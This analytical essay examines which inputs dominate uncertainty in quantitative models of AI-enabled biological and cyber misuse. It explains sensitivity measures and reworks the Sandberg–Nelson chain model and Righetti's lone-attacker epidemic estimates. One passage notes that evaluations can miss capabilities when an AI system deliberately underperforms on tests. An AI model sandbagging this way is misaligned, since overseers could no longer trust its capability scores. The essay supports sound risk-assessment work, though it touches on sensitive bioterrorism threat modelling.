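# Which inputs dominate uncertainty in quantitative models of AI-enabled biological and cyber harm

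## How misuse risk is calculated and how the influence of each input is measured

Quantitative models of AI misuse estimate how much harm people could do with the help of AI, usually in deaths or dollars per year. Most published models cover AI systems that help someone make and release a pathogen, or that help criminals or governments attack computer systems. AI companies already test their systems for such abilities, but the scores only measure what a system can do. A regulator who wants to know how many people might die needs a model to turn those scores into an estimate of deaths. The form of these models comes largely from the nuclear industry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of reactor accidents as the first large attempt to break a catastrophe into smaller events, give each a probability, and combine them.

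Estimates of misuse risk have very wide margins. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers cause an expected 2,000 deaths a year at baseline, with a 90% range (5th to 95th percentile) of 146 to 35,000. Sensitivity analysis is the study of which inputs produce such a wide range, and which one would narrow it most if it were known precisely.

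### The common formula

Nearly all the models multiply four numbers:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success probability × severity

Attackers are the people or organisations that attempt an attack in a given year, and their number times the attempts each makes gives the attempt rate. Success probability is the chance that an attempt causes the intended harm. Severity is the number of deaths, or the loss in dollars, from one success. Multiplying attempt rate, success probability and severity gives the expected annual harm, an average that includes years with no attack. If an attack has one chance in a thousand of succeeding each year and would kill two million people, the expected annual harm is 2,000 deaths, although in almost every year nobody dies. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers such an average insufficient for a risk-averse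 decision maker, who cares more about the extremes.

Papers divide the risk formula into different terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses three, one of which is the number of attacks per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also starts with three, but for misuse it splits the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes. It separates them because AI could affect each differently, by giving more people an incentive to attack and by letting each attacker work faster.

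Models usually calculate an attack's chance of success from the chances of its individual steps. An attack that needs ten steps, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about 11% of the time. If attackers have several routes through one step, with chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model with only one route at such a step understates the chance of success.

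AI uplift is the change in any of these numbers when attackers have a given AI system. Uplifts also multiply, so a system that doubled the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the chance of success would raise expected harm eightfold, even if the harm from each successful attack stayed the same.

Intent has no separate place in the formula because it is already inside the number of attackers. An attacker is somebody both able and willing, so

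attackers = capable people × intent

where intent is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. Righetti calls this the radicalisation rate and counts as trying, roughly, at least a month of effort towards turning a virus into a weapon. It is worth keeping the two apart, since the evidence for them is so unequal. Degree statistics and wealth surveys give a fair count of people with the training and the money. For intent, Righetti rates the evidence as low, notes that experts disagree, and suggests that national security agencies may hold private data. When a modeller asks experts for one figure for the number of attackers, the doubt about intent is still in it, but no reader can see how large it is.

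### From expert judgement to a distribution

Data on attacks with AI are scarce, so most inputs come from experts. The method of Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and means of attack. The cyber categories alone allow 560 combinations, of which the authors keep a handful.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and success into its steps.
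3. Estimate every factor for attackers without AI, from incident reports and historical rates.
4. Choose a measurable indicator of AI ability. In practice this is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of total risk.

For each factor, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. To test the review process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, and the cybersecurity expert who reviewed it objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but there was only one reviewer,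 who knew that some values might be false, and the test has no bearing on biology, where experts have far fewer cases to go on.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the inputs. The modeller fits a probability distribution to each input's range, then a computer draws a random value for every input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The products form the distribution of results, and the 90% range excludes the lowest and highest 5%. Murray and colleagues take all the inputs in a given draw from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces high risk estimates. Mixing experts within a draw would often combine one expert's pessimism about one factor with another's optimism about a different factor, which would make the spread too narrow.

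Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The throw of a fair die is random but its odds are known (aleatory uncertainty), whereas if the die may be loaded, the odds themselves are in doubt (epistemic uncertainty). The simulation by Murray and colleagues covers only doubt about the odds, so it gives a range of possible values for the yearly average, and any actual year could fall far outside that range. Murray and colleagues also note that their experts' ranges describe average damage and leave out the worst cases, which probably understates the risk wherever a few disasters account for much of the total. If so, the omission would also make severity look less influential than it is.

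### Changing one input, or all of them

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller moves one input from the low end of its range to the high end, holds the others at their central values, and records how much the result changes. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) dismisses this as a perfunctory test of robustness, which goes a little too far for a formula that only multiplies. In such a formula, tenfold severity means tenfold harm whatever the other inputs are, so the method ranks independent inputs correctly if the modeller measures the change as a ratio. The method is weaker at showing how much harm an input can add in absolute terms. Tenfold severity may add a few expected deaths a year if attacks are rare and usually fail, and many thousands if they are common, but the method cannot show this difference because it keeps the other inputs at their central values.

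Global sensitivity analysis varies all inputs together over their full ranges. The best-known measures are the Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the result. Write Y for the result and Xᵢ for one input. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

or the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input. The total index is

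Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except i. This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if everything except that input were known. It includes interactions, meaning effects that depend on two or more inputs at once. First-order indices cannot add up to more than 1, while total indices can, because each interaction counts once for every input that takes part in it. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, like the Sobol approach for its easy interpretation but list two drawbacks: it requires independent inputs, and it reduces all uncertainty to a variance. In a model of rare catastrophes, a few enormous outcomes can supply most of that variance.

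The Borgonovo delta index compares whole distributions. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) gives the definition as half the average distance between two probability densities:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the result, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once the input Xᵢ is known. For intent, for example, the two curves show the spread of possible death tolls before and after the level of intent is known. The delta index for intent is half the area between these curves, averaged over the levels intent might have. It ranges from 0, where knowing the input does not change the density of the result, to 1.

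Delta has a practical advantage over Sobol indices for harm models, whose results may be given in deaths or in the logarithm of deaths. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) explains that delta-type indices do not change under a smooth, invertible change of scale, such as taking logarithms. Sobol indices stay the same only under a shift or a change of units, so they can differ sharply between the two scales.

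### Shares on a logarithmic scale

Because expected harm is the product of attackers, attempts, success probability and severity, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. When the inputs are independent, the variances of these logarithms also add up, so each input has a definite share of the variance in log harm, with no interaction terms.

Suppose further that each input is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle, 3.29 in all. A published 90% range is then enough to work out an input's share:

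σᵢ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

log-variance share = σᵢ² / Σσ²

A hundredfold range gives σ = 1.40 and σ² = 1.96, while a tenfold range gives σ = 0.70 and σ² = 0.49, so the hundredfold input contributes four times as much variance. Only the ratio between the ends of the range matters, so an intent estimate between one in ten million and one in 100,000 adds as much uncertainty as a death toll between 100,000 and ten million.

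The formula is rough for probabilities near 1 because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. The limit of 1 also restricts how much such a probability can contribute to the total uncertainty. A success probability between 20% and 90% spans a factor of 4.5, which gives a σ² of about 0.2, a tenth of what a hundredfold range contributes. Murray and colleagues make a similar point qualitatively, expecting expert disagreement about unbounded quantities, such as the number of attackers, to deserve attention before disagreement about probabilities. Very small probabilities can still contribute as much as other quantities, since a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 also spans a factor of 100.

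### A worked example with two factors

Take a product of two independent lognormal factors, a wide one with a log-variance of 2 and a narrow one with a log-variance of 1. Their 90% ranges span factors of about 105 and 27, and the range of the product spans a factor of about 300. On the logarithmic scale the wide factor has two thirds of the variance and the narrow one a third. In deaths or dollars, the first-order Sobol index of a lognormal factor is

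Sᵢ = (exp(σᵢ²) − 1) / (exp(Σσ²) − 1)

which comes to 6.39/19.09 for the wide factor and 1.72/19.09 for the narrow one.

| Measure | Wide factor | Narrow factor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-variance share | 67% | 33% | none |
| First-order Sobol index, raw scale | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Total Sobol index, raw scale | 0.91 | 0.67 | included in both |
| Borgonovo delta, either scale | 0.40 | 0.22 | not separated |

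Every measure ranks the wide factor first, but the measures give different pictures of how much learning its true value would reduce uncertainty. On the raw scale, learning it removes on average only a third of the variance, and more than half of the variance comes from the interaction between the two factors. This interaction arises because the factors are multiplied. If the wide factor turns out to be low, the product is small regardless of the narrow factor. If it turns out to be high, it magnifies the remaining uncertainty about the narrow factor, and the uncertainty in deaths can be larger than it was before. The reduction is easier to see on the logarithmic scale, where the range shrinks from 300-fold to 27-fold, though that is still a wide range, such as 1,000 to 27,000 deaths a year.

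The contrast grows as factors are added. With four independent factors of log-variance 1, each accounts for 25% of the variance on the logarithmic scale but has a first-order index of only 0.03 on the raw scale, where interactions account for 87% of the variance. A low first-order index in a model of this kind is poor evidence that an input is unimportant, because any product of several very uncertain factors will have low first-order indices.

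All of these figures assume that the inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, find that most current models make the same assumption and that it can rarely be justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at different steps should rise together. More people would also presumably attempt an attack that was likelier to work, a link that Murray and colleagues acknowledge but leave out. In the two-factor example, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms would widen the range of the product from 300-fold to about 1,000-fold, and there is no simple rule for dividing the uncertainty between the factors. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for such cases, a method from game theory that divides joint effects among the inputs so that the shares still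 add up to the total variance. Finding the correlations is harder, because someone has to guess one for each pair of inputs, and five inputs have ten pairs while ten inputs have forty-five.

Testers may fail to draw out all that an AI system can do, either because they make too little effort or because the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect, though they have not calculated it, that this possibility would have more influence than any other parameter if modellers represented it explicitly, because it would raise the risk in all scenarios at once. A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that a model includes, so it would miss this one if modellers left it out.

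### High, rising and uncertain

When people ask which input "drives" misuse risk, they may mean which one makes the risk high, which makes it rise with AI, or which makes it uncertain. The answers can differ widely. In a model of engineered epidemics, for example, severity makes the risk high because each successful attack could kill millions of people. It also makes the risk uncertain if nobody knows whether the toll would be 100,000 or ten million. But if AI only helps people make viruses that are already known, severity doesn't contribute to the increase in risk.

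*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley attribution to explain the rise in risk and delta indices to explain the uncertainty. Shapley attribution here divides the difference in risk between the cases with and without AI among the factors that changed.

An input can be important for setting thresholds or explaining a rise in risk without being the main source of uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls success probability "the critical parameter for threshold design" because evaluators can in principle measure it and AI affects it most immediately. Those are good reasons to build a threshold around it, but they don't show whether it causes most of the spread in expected deaths. The paper could not settle that, because it gives no values for the frequency or the harm of biological attacks. *Non-Great-Power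 Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) grades in words how likely the attempt rate, success rate and severity of catastrophic terrorism are to increase, so it also addresses the rise in risk rather than the sources of uncertainty.

Participants at a workshop convened by Jackson and colleagues went further and argued that different decisions may call for different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is precise near that threshold. A regulator choosing between safeguards needs a model that accurately represents how each one interrupts an attack. Two models that disagree widely about total harm may still rank the safeguards in the same order.

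### Why shared factors cancel in a ratio

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose that AI changes only the success probability, from P to P′, and leaves attackers (N), attempts (A) and severity (H) alone. Then

risk with AI / risk without AI = (N × A × P′ × H) / (N × A × P × H) = P′ / P

When risk with AI is divided by risk without it, any factor that AI leaves unchanged cancels out, however uncertain it is. In Righetti's estimates, an AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Both rise about sevenfold because deaths per epidemic are the same with and without the AI system. Murray and colleagues define some of their cyber results as ratios. "Efficacy uplift" is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability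 without it, and "volume uplift" is the same ratio for the number of attacks, so neither includes damage per attack.

An invented example shows how a ranking can turn over. The percentages are log-variance shares, worked out from the ranges in the second column.

| Input | 90% range | Share for deaths with AI | Share for deaths added by AI | Share for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted per year | 0.01 to 1 | 43% | 40% | 0% |
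| Success probability without AI | 1% to 10% | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Factor by which AI multiplies success | 1.5 to 6 | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 100,000 to 10 million | 43% | 40% | 0% |

(The third column exceeds 100% because of rounding. For the deaths that AI adds, the relevant quantity is the multiplier minus one, which runs from 0.5 to 5.)

The effect of AI is the least important of the four uncertainties if the analyst reports total deaths, but the only one that matters if the analyst reports the ratio. A ratio suits the question of whether a new AI system makes matters worse. A regulator who must weigh the added deaths against the benefits of releasing the system needs the difference instead, which is subject to the full uncertainty about attack rates and severity.

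A shared factor cancels out of the ratio only under two conditions. First, the simulation must use the same draw of the factor with and without AI. If it draws severity separately for each case, uncertainty about severity enters the ratio twice instead of cancelling. Second, the factor must be the same for every group of attackers. If doctoral biologists and untrained people differ in intent, and AI helps the untrained more, the groups' relative intent affects the ratio even though AI has not changed anyone's intent.

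### How few models have a formal analysis

Many modelling studies do not use global sensitivity analysis, even in fields with long modelling traditions. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed highly cited papers and found that 41% used global analysis, 34% used one-at-a-time analysis, and the remaining 25% had an unclear method or no analysis. *sensobol* (2021), a paper on software for computing Sobol indices, attributes the limited use of global analysis to a lack of skills and resources, ignorance of the methods, and reluctance, since an honest analysis may reveal so much uncertainty that the model is no longer useful for policy.

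That last reason applies especially to AI misuse. Jackson and colleagues report that where data are sparse, small changes in assumptions can change results greatly, and that conclusions may shift across the plausible range of an input. They name two promising checks on a model's internal quality, which are sensitivity analysis and testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply them. Passing these checks would not prove a model accurate, because no AI-enabled catastrophe has occurred to compare it with.

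The delta indices of Murray and colleagues suggest that all four factors contribute about equally to uncertainty in nine cyber models. These indices appear to be the only formal global measure published for a misuse model, and there seems to be nothing comparable for biology. Searches of preprints from 2026 or earlier found no Sobol-type analyses of biological misuse models. The searches did not cover medical journals or use the name of the Morris method, a related technique that averages the slope of the result over the range of each input, so they may have missed an analysis. Without one, the biological inputs can be ranked only from what modellers state in words or from log-variance shares calculated from the ranges they publish.

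## A 2020 model comparing biohackers, postdocs and governments

A single figure for the number of attackers combines amateurs with states, but which inputs matter most depends on which group is behind most of the risk. The number and intent of amateurs deserve the most study if a large crowd of them poses most of the risk, but a better count of them would change very little if a few governments do. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) addressed this question in *Who Should We Fear More*, published in *Health Security* before today's AI systems existed. Their theoretical model is about who the perpetrator would probably be if a biological attack took place, and it rests on three assumptions.

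- An attack is a chain of N steps, running from intent to the biological event. The actor must pass all of them, and the steps are independent.
- Actors differ in power, a single quantity that stands for resources and ability. Power follows a power law, the pattern found in city sizes, with a great many small values and a few enormous ones.
- The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs through the middle of the range and levels off near 1 for strong ones.

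Sandberg and Nelson conclude from these assumptions that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do.

### Numbers against chances

The first two results follow from a comparison of two groups. Suppose there are n₁ weak actors, each with chance p₁ of passing a step, and n₂ strong actors with chance p₂. If everyone tries once, the weak group can expect n₁ × p₁ᴺ successes and the strong group n₂ × p₂ᴺ. The weak group is ahead when

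n₁ / n₂ > (p₂ / p₁)ᴺ

or, solved for the number of steps,

N < ln(n₁ / n₂) / ln(p₂ / p₁)

The strong group's advantage in ability compounds with every step, but the weak group's advantage in numbers does not. If there are 10,000 weak actors for each strong one, and a strong actor is ten times as likely to pass each step, the two groups are level at four steps. Each added step multiplies the strong group's success relative to the weak group's by ten, and each removed step divides it by ten, which is why the lead changes so quickly.

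To bring in the power law, the S-curve needs a formula. One simple choice that fits the description is

p(x) = xᵏ / (xᵏ + dᵏ)

where x is an actor's power, d is the power that gives an even chance of passing a step, and k sets how steeply the chance rises. The table uses this curve with k = 1 and d = 10, together with invented numbers for the three groups in the paper's title: 10,000 biohackers of power 1, 100 postdocs of power 10, and one government of power 100. Their chances of passing an ordinary step are 9%, 50% and 91%.

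| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, all groups | Biohackers' share | Postdocs' share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| 7 | 1.3 | under 0.1% | 60% | 40% |
| 7, four of them easier | 9.7 | 5% | 88% | 7% |
| 3 | 21 | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| 2 | 108 | 76% | 23% | 1% |

(On an easier step the power needed for an even chance drops from 10 to 1, so the three groups pass it 50%, 91% and 99% of the time.)

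When the number of steps falls from ten to two, most of the risk shifts from the government to the biohackers, even though no actor has become more capable or more willing. For intermediate numbers of steps, the postdocs pose the most risk, which would not show up in a comparison of only the strongest and weakest actors.

Making steps easier also raises the biohackers' share of the risk much less than removing them does. When four of the seven steps become easier, the biohackers' expected successes rise about 900-fold, compared with 11-fold for the postdocs and 1.4-fold for the government. The biohackers still account for only 5% of the risk, because they started with almost none of it. Removing the four steps altogether would raise their share to 36%.

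### Which exponents favour the weak

In a power law the density of actors at power x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the exponent. Sorted into bands that each cover a tenfold range of power, the number of actors falls by a factor of 10^(α−1) from one band to the next. The table has a hundredfold fall, so α is 3. The risk from each band is the number of actors in it times their chance of completing the chain:

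risk(x) ∝ x^(−(α−1)) × p(x)ᴺ

For actors well below d, p(x) is roughly (x/d)ᵏ, so the risk is proportional to x^(kN − (α−1)). Well above d, nearly every actor passes every step, so the risk depends only on the number of actors, which falls as x rises. This leaves two cases.

- If kN is no greater than α − 1, risk falls all the way up the scale and the weakest band carries the most.
- If kN is greater than α − 1, risk rises with power at first, peaks, and then falls. The peak is at the power where the chance of passing a step equals 1 − (α−1)/(kN).

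In the invented example, the changeover comes at two steps. With seven steps, the peak is at a power of 25, where an actor passes each step 71% of the time and the whole chain about 9% of the time. For k = 1, the peak moves up roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so with a long chain it falls among stronger actors, but never the very strongest, because there are too few of them.

Sandberg and Nelson discuss the number of steps and their difficulty when summarising their results. They do not mention testing other exponents, and they do not rank the inputs by how much uncertainty each causes. The invented example suggests that the exponent matters about as much as the length of the chain. The next table keeps one government and varies the numbers of postdocs and biohackers.

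| Fall in numbers for each tenfold rise in power | α | Government's share, seven steps | Biohackers' share, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 87% | 4% |
| 100 times | 3 | 40% | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 4 | 6% | 86% |

Measuring the exponent would not be enough to determine the result, because power has no natural unit. Measuring power in squared dollars instead of dollars would halve both α − 1 and k. Only their ratio affects the result, which compares how fast the number of actors falls with how fast their chances improve as power increases.

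Errors in the number of actors probably matter less than errors in their relative chances of passing each step. In the two-group formula, if strong actors are ten times as likely as weak ones to pass each step, a tenfold error in the number of weak actors moves the break-even point by one step. But if strong actors are really only three times as likely, break-even moves from four steps to more than eight. Errors in the relative chances also compound when they run in the same direction at every step, so a twofold error at each of seven steps makes the comparison wrong by a factor of 128.

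Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, used a chain of five steps and estimated the chance of passing each from an OpenAI experiment. In that experiment 100 people wrote plans, half using only the internet and half using a chatbot as well. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, and Walsh used the scores as stand-ins for probabilities. Across 10,000 simulated runs, the chance of completing all five steps averaged 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it, a 3.4-fold rise. Raising the chance of passing each step from about 35% to 44% would have the same effect. Yet Walsh reports that OpenAI found no statistical difference in people's ability to develop a plan. Multiplying the five probabilities turned a gap that might have been due to chance into one that looks substantial, and writing a plan that scores well is still far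 from completing an attack.

The number of steps is also partly the modeller's choice. Splitting a step with a 25% chance of success into two with 50% each doesn't change the overall probability. But in a model that applies the same S-curve to every step, dividing the same attack into more steps shifts the estimated risk towards more capable actors. Walsh cautions that chain models may oversimplify parts of a scenario, and that a real attack need not include every step.

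### One very hard step

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for attacks on a catastrophic scale, one stage of development is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it. If so, only malicious actors with large resources could succeed, and better biotechnology or AI would not change that. Montague presents this as a correction of the 2020 paper, reading it as having found that weak actors as a class posed most of the danger. The paper's main finding is nearly the reverse. In its model, weak actors pose most of the danger only once the chain becomes short, and a step that only strong actors can pass would reinforce the main finding.

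But a hard step shifts the risk towards stronger groups only if they are more likely to pass it. If every group has the same one-in-a-million chance, attacks become far rarer but each group's share of the risk stays the same, because the shares depend on the ratio between the groups' chances. On the S-curve used above, an ordinary step favours the government over a biohacker by a factor of 10 and an extremely hard one by a factor of 100, so one extremely hard step changes the ratio only as much as two ordinary ones. Montague's conclusion therefore also requires that large programmes can get past the obstacle. The paper argues for this on theoretical grounds and acknowledges a lack of empirical data. Its range for the difficulty spans a factor of a thousand.

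A hard step limits the expected number of successes, however easy the other steps become. If 10,000 biohackers try once each, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the hard step, the expected number of successes is at most 0.01.

The two possibilities call for different policies. If most of the risk comes from strong actors, Montague would focus on intelligence work, because a large weapons programme leaves a large footprint, and would put less emphasis on controlling who may use biotechnology. Sandberg and Nelson instead recommend keeping the steps difficult and hard to bypass, which matters most if weak actors are close to overtaking strong ones as a source of risk. Nelson has since argued, with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that a narrow focus on lone attackers has left states and terrorist groups under-examined. The blogger almauroni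 quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Intent, severity and detection

Under the 2020 model's stated assumptions, actors differ only in power. The chain starts from intent, but no assumption makes intent vary between a government and an amateur who might act on a grudge. Treating intent as one more step on the S-curve would be worse, since it would make powerful actors more willing to attack simply because they are more able. In the ten-step example, the government accounts for 80% of the risk. If it were ten times less willing to attack than the others, its share would drop to 28%.

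The model also leaves out severity. It identifies who is likely to have caused an event, and counts a small outbreak the same as a pandemic. If deaths per attack rose in proportion to the attacker's power, the biohackers' share of expected deaths in the three-step example would be 4% instead of 36%, and the government's would be 36% instead of 4%. Severity that rises with power has exactly the same effect as a lower exponent, and intent that falls with power has the same effect as a higher one. Someone who knew the distribution of power perfectly could therefore still get the ranking wrong by ignoring severity or intent.

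The model also has no separate term for detection, although the chance of passing each step could include it. A 10% risk of being caught at each of seven steps would roughly halve the number of successes without changing any group's share of them. The shares would change only if some groups were easier to catch than others, and it is unclear which groups those would be. Large programmes are more visible, but a government programme does not have to hide from its own police.

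### The ESM3 paper

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply the 2020 result to an actual AI system, the protein-design model ESM3. Anyone can download its smallest version. They argue that the European Union's AI Act should cover such models but does not meaningfully do so at present. As part of the case, they go through a chain of seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four easier. They describe the judgement as subjective and grade it in words such as "realistic possibility".

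Qureshi and colleagues cite Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper to answer an objection they attribute to Peppin and colleagues, that biological tools add real-world risk only if they "unilaterally affect the chain", apparently meaning the whole chain. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the paper proved that if biological events and actors follow a power law, making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

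The direction is right, and the objection fails if it means that a tool must help at every step. But neither point depends on a power law, because raising one factor in any product of independent probabilities raises the product as long as none of the others is zero. The 2020 abstract assumes a power law for the power of actors and does not mention one for events.

The argument is loose in saying that the chain is "effectively" shortened, because making a step easier is equivalent to removing it only if the actor is then almost certain to pass it. In the invented example, easing four steps helped a biohacker about as much as removing 2.8 steps, but that assumed a tenfold reduction in the power required. The ESM3 paper gives no comparable figure, and verbal grades of plausibility cannot supply one. If an actor already passed each of the four steps 90% of the time, perfect help with all of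 them would raise the chance of success by only about half.

Whether ESM3 shifts the risk to weak actors depends on who can use it and which step is hardest. Qureshi and colleagues cite such actors when they call for proactive regulation of a diffuse population. But they also write that ESM3 would serve people with sufficient biological expertise, and that chatbots might close part of the gap for novices but would not provide a laboratory or materials. This suggests that ESM3 would raise the risk from postdocs at least as much as from biohackers. And if the hardest step is one of the three that ESM3 doesn't affect, that step would limit novices as much as before.

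## A 2025 model of epidemics started by lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, builds partly on Sandberg and Nelson's chain model, which has no measured quantities and leaves out severity and differences in intent between groups. Righetti supplies estimates for the quantities in the chain, and for severity and intent. Righetti's model covers attacks in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It excludes states, better-resourced groups and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person.

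### Six parameters and three groups

The model multiplies six parameters. It calculates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else:

deaths per year = (A × L × O × R, summed over the groups) × E × D

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others | Evidence, as Righetti rates it |
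|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the training and the money | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) | high |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% | low |
| O: share of those who would also succeed outside a laboratory study | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) | medium |
| R: intent, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | low |
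| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same | low |
| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same | high |

(Brackets hold 90% ranges. For the laboratory success of "others", Righetti gives 0.1% in the summary and 0.05% in the detailed estimates, which makes little difference to the totals.)

A × L × O is the number of capable people, R is intent, E is the rest of the success probability, and D is severity. The laboratory success term already accounts for people who give up. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in a month of effort, about a third last three months and 8% last a year.

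Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, which give 89,000 capable people (23,000 to 405,000), a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic (0.02% to 1.4%) and 2,000 expected deaths a year (146 to 35,000). Each simulation calculates expected deaths under one set of assumptions, and 2,000 is the median across simulations. The average is higher because a few sets of assumptions produce very large numbers of deaths. If the results are roughly lognormal, the average is about 8,000.

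One label in the published summary is wrong. It describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that 67% of PhDs fail and only 26% of novices do. Under that reading, multiplying the central estimates gives about 306,000 capable people at baseline and, in the first AI scenario (described below), a 2.7% yearly chance of an epidemic. The published figures are 89,000 and 1.05%. Treating O as the share who get through gives 124,000 people and 1.1%, which is much closer. It also fits the detailed estimates, where Righetti calls the same figures success rates and argues that PhDs should do better. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that STEM bachelors already pose half of the risk and PhDs a third.

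### Two AI scenarios

The first scenario assumes that an AI system has passed two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10 percentage points of STEM bachelors to make a virus of a certain difficulty within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti translates this into the following changes:

- Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM bachelors, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others.
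- Intent doubles among STEM bachelors and others, because more people may try something that is likelier to work.
- Operational success stays the same. AI would help with planning, but the larger group of capable people would be less able on average, and Righetti assumes that the two effects cancel.

So the second test, on attack plans, changes none of the numbers by itself. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%), because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low intent. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000). Without the assumption about intent, the central estimates give a fourfold rise, to about 8,500 deaths a year.

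In the second scenario, AI also helps identify viruses that could cause an outbreak on the scale of COVID-19. Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic after a release from 20% to 30% and the average severity from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. Expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, and nearly all of the increase over the first scenario comes from the higher severity.

### From experts' intent to novices'

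Multiplying the central estimates for each group shows which groups would carry out the attacks, counting only attacks by people able to complete them.

| Group | Attacks per year, baseline | Share | Attacks per year, first AI scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.0060 | 74% | 0.0121 | 21% |
| STEM bachelors | 0.0016 | 19% | 0.0343 | 60% |
| Others | 0.0005 | 6% | 0.0104 | 18% |
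| All | 0.0081 | | 0.0568 | |

These shares are recalculated, but Righetti's own baseline attack rates for the three groups split almost the same way, at 70%, 20% and 10%. The published summary gives 33% for novices' operational success, but the results table gives 26%. Using 33% instead would lower the PhDs' baseline share to 70% and raise the STEM bachelors' share in the AI scenario to 63%.

The AI scenario therefore changes which group's intent estimate matters most. At baseline, correcting a tenfold underestimate of PhDs' intent would raise total risk almost eightfold, while correcting the same error for STEM bachelors would raise it less than threefold. In the AI scenario, the increase would be sixfold for STEM bachelors and threefold for PhDs. An intelligence agency that focused on why trained biologists turn violent would be studying the more important group today, but not after such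 an AI system became available.

This conclusion depends on the groups' relative willingness to attack. At baseline there are about 2.6 capable STEM bachelors for each capable PhD, so PhDs account for more attacks only if they are more than 2.6 times as willing. Righetti assumes they are ten times as willing. In the AI scenario there are 14 capable STEM bachelors for each capable PhD, and the assumed difference in willingness is fivefold. Both assumptions are some way from the break-even point, but each group's intent has a hundredfold range, and there is little evidence on the difference between them.

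The change is also less certain for deaths than for attacks, because Righetti gives every group's epidemics the same severity. If epidemics started by PhDs were more than about three times as deadly as those started by STEM bachelors, PhDs would still account for more deaths in the AI scenario. One comment, apparently shared by four reviewers, suggests that PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times more harm.

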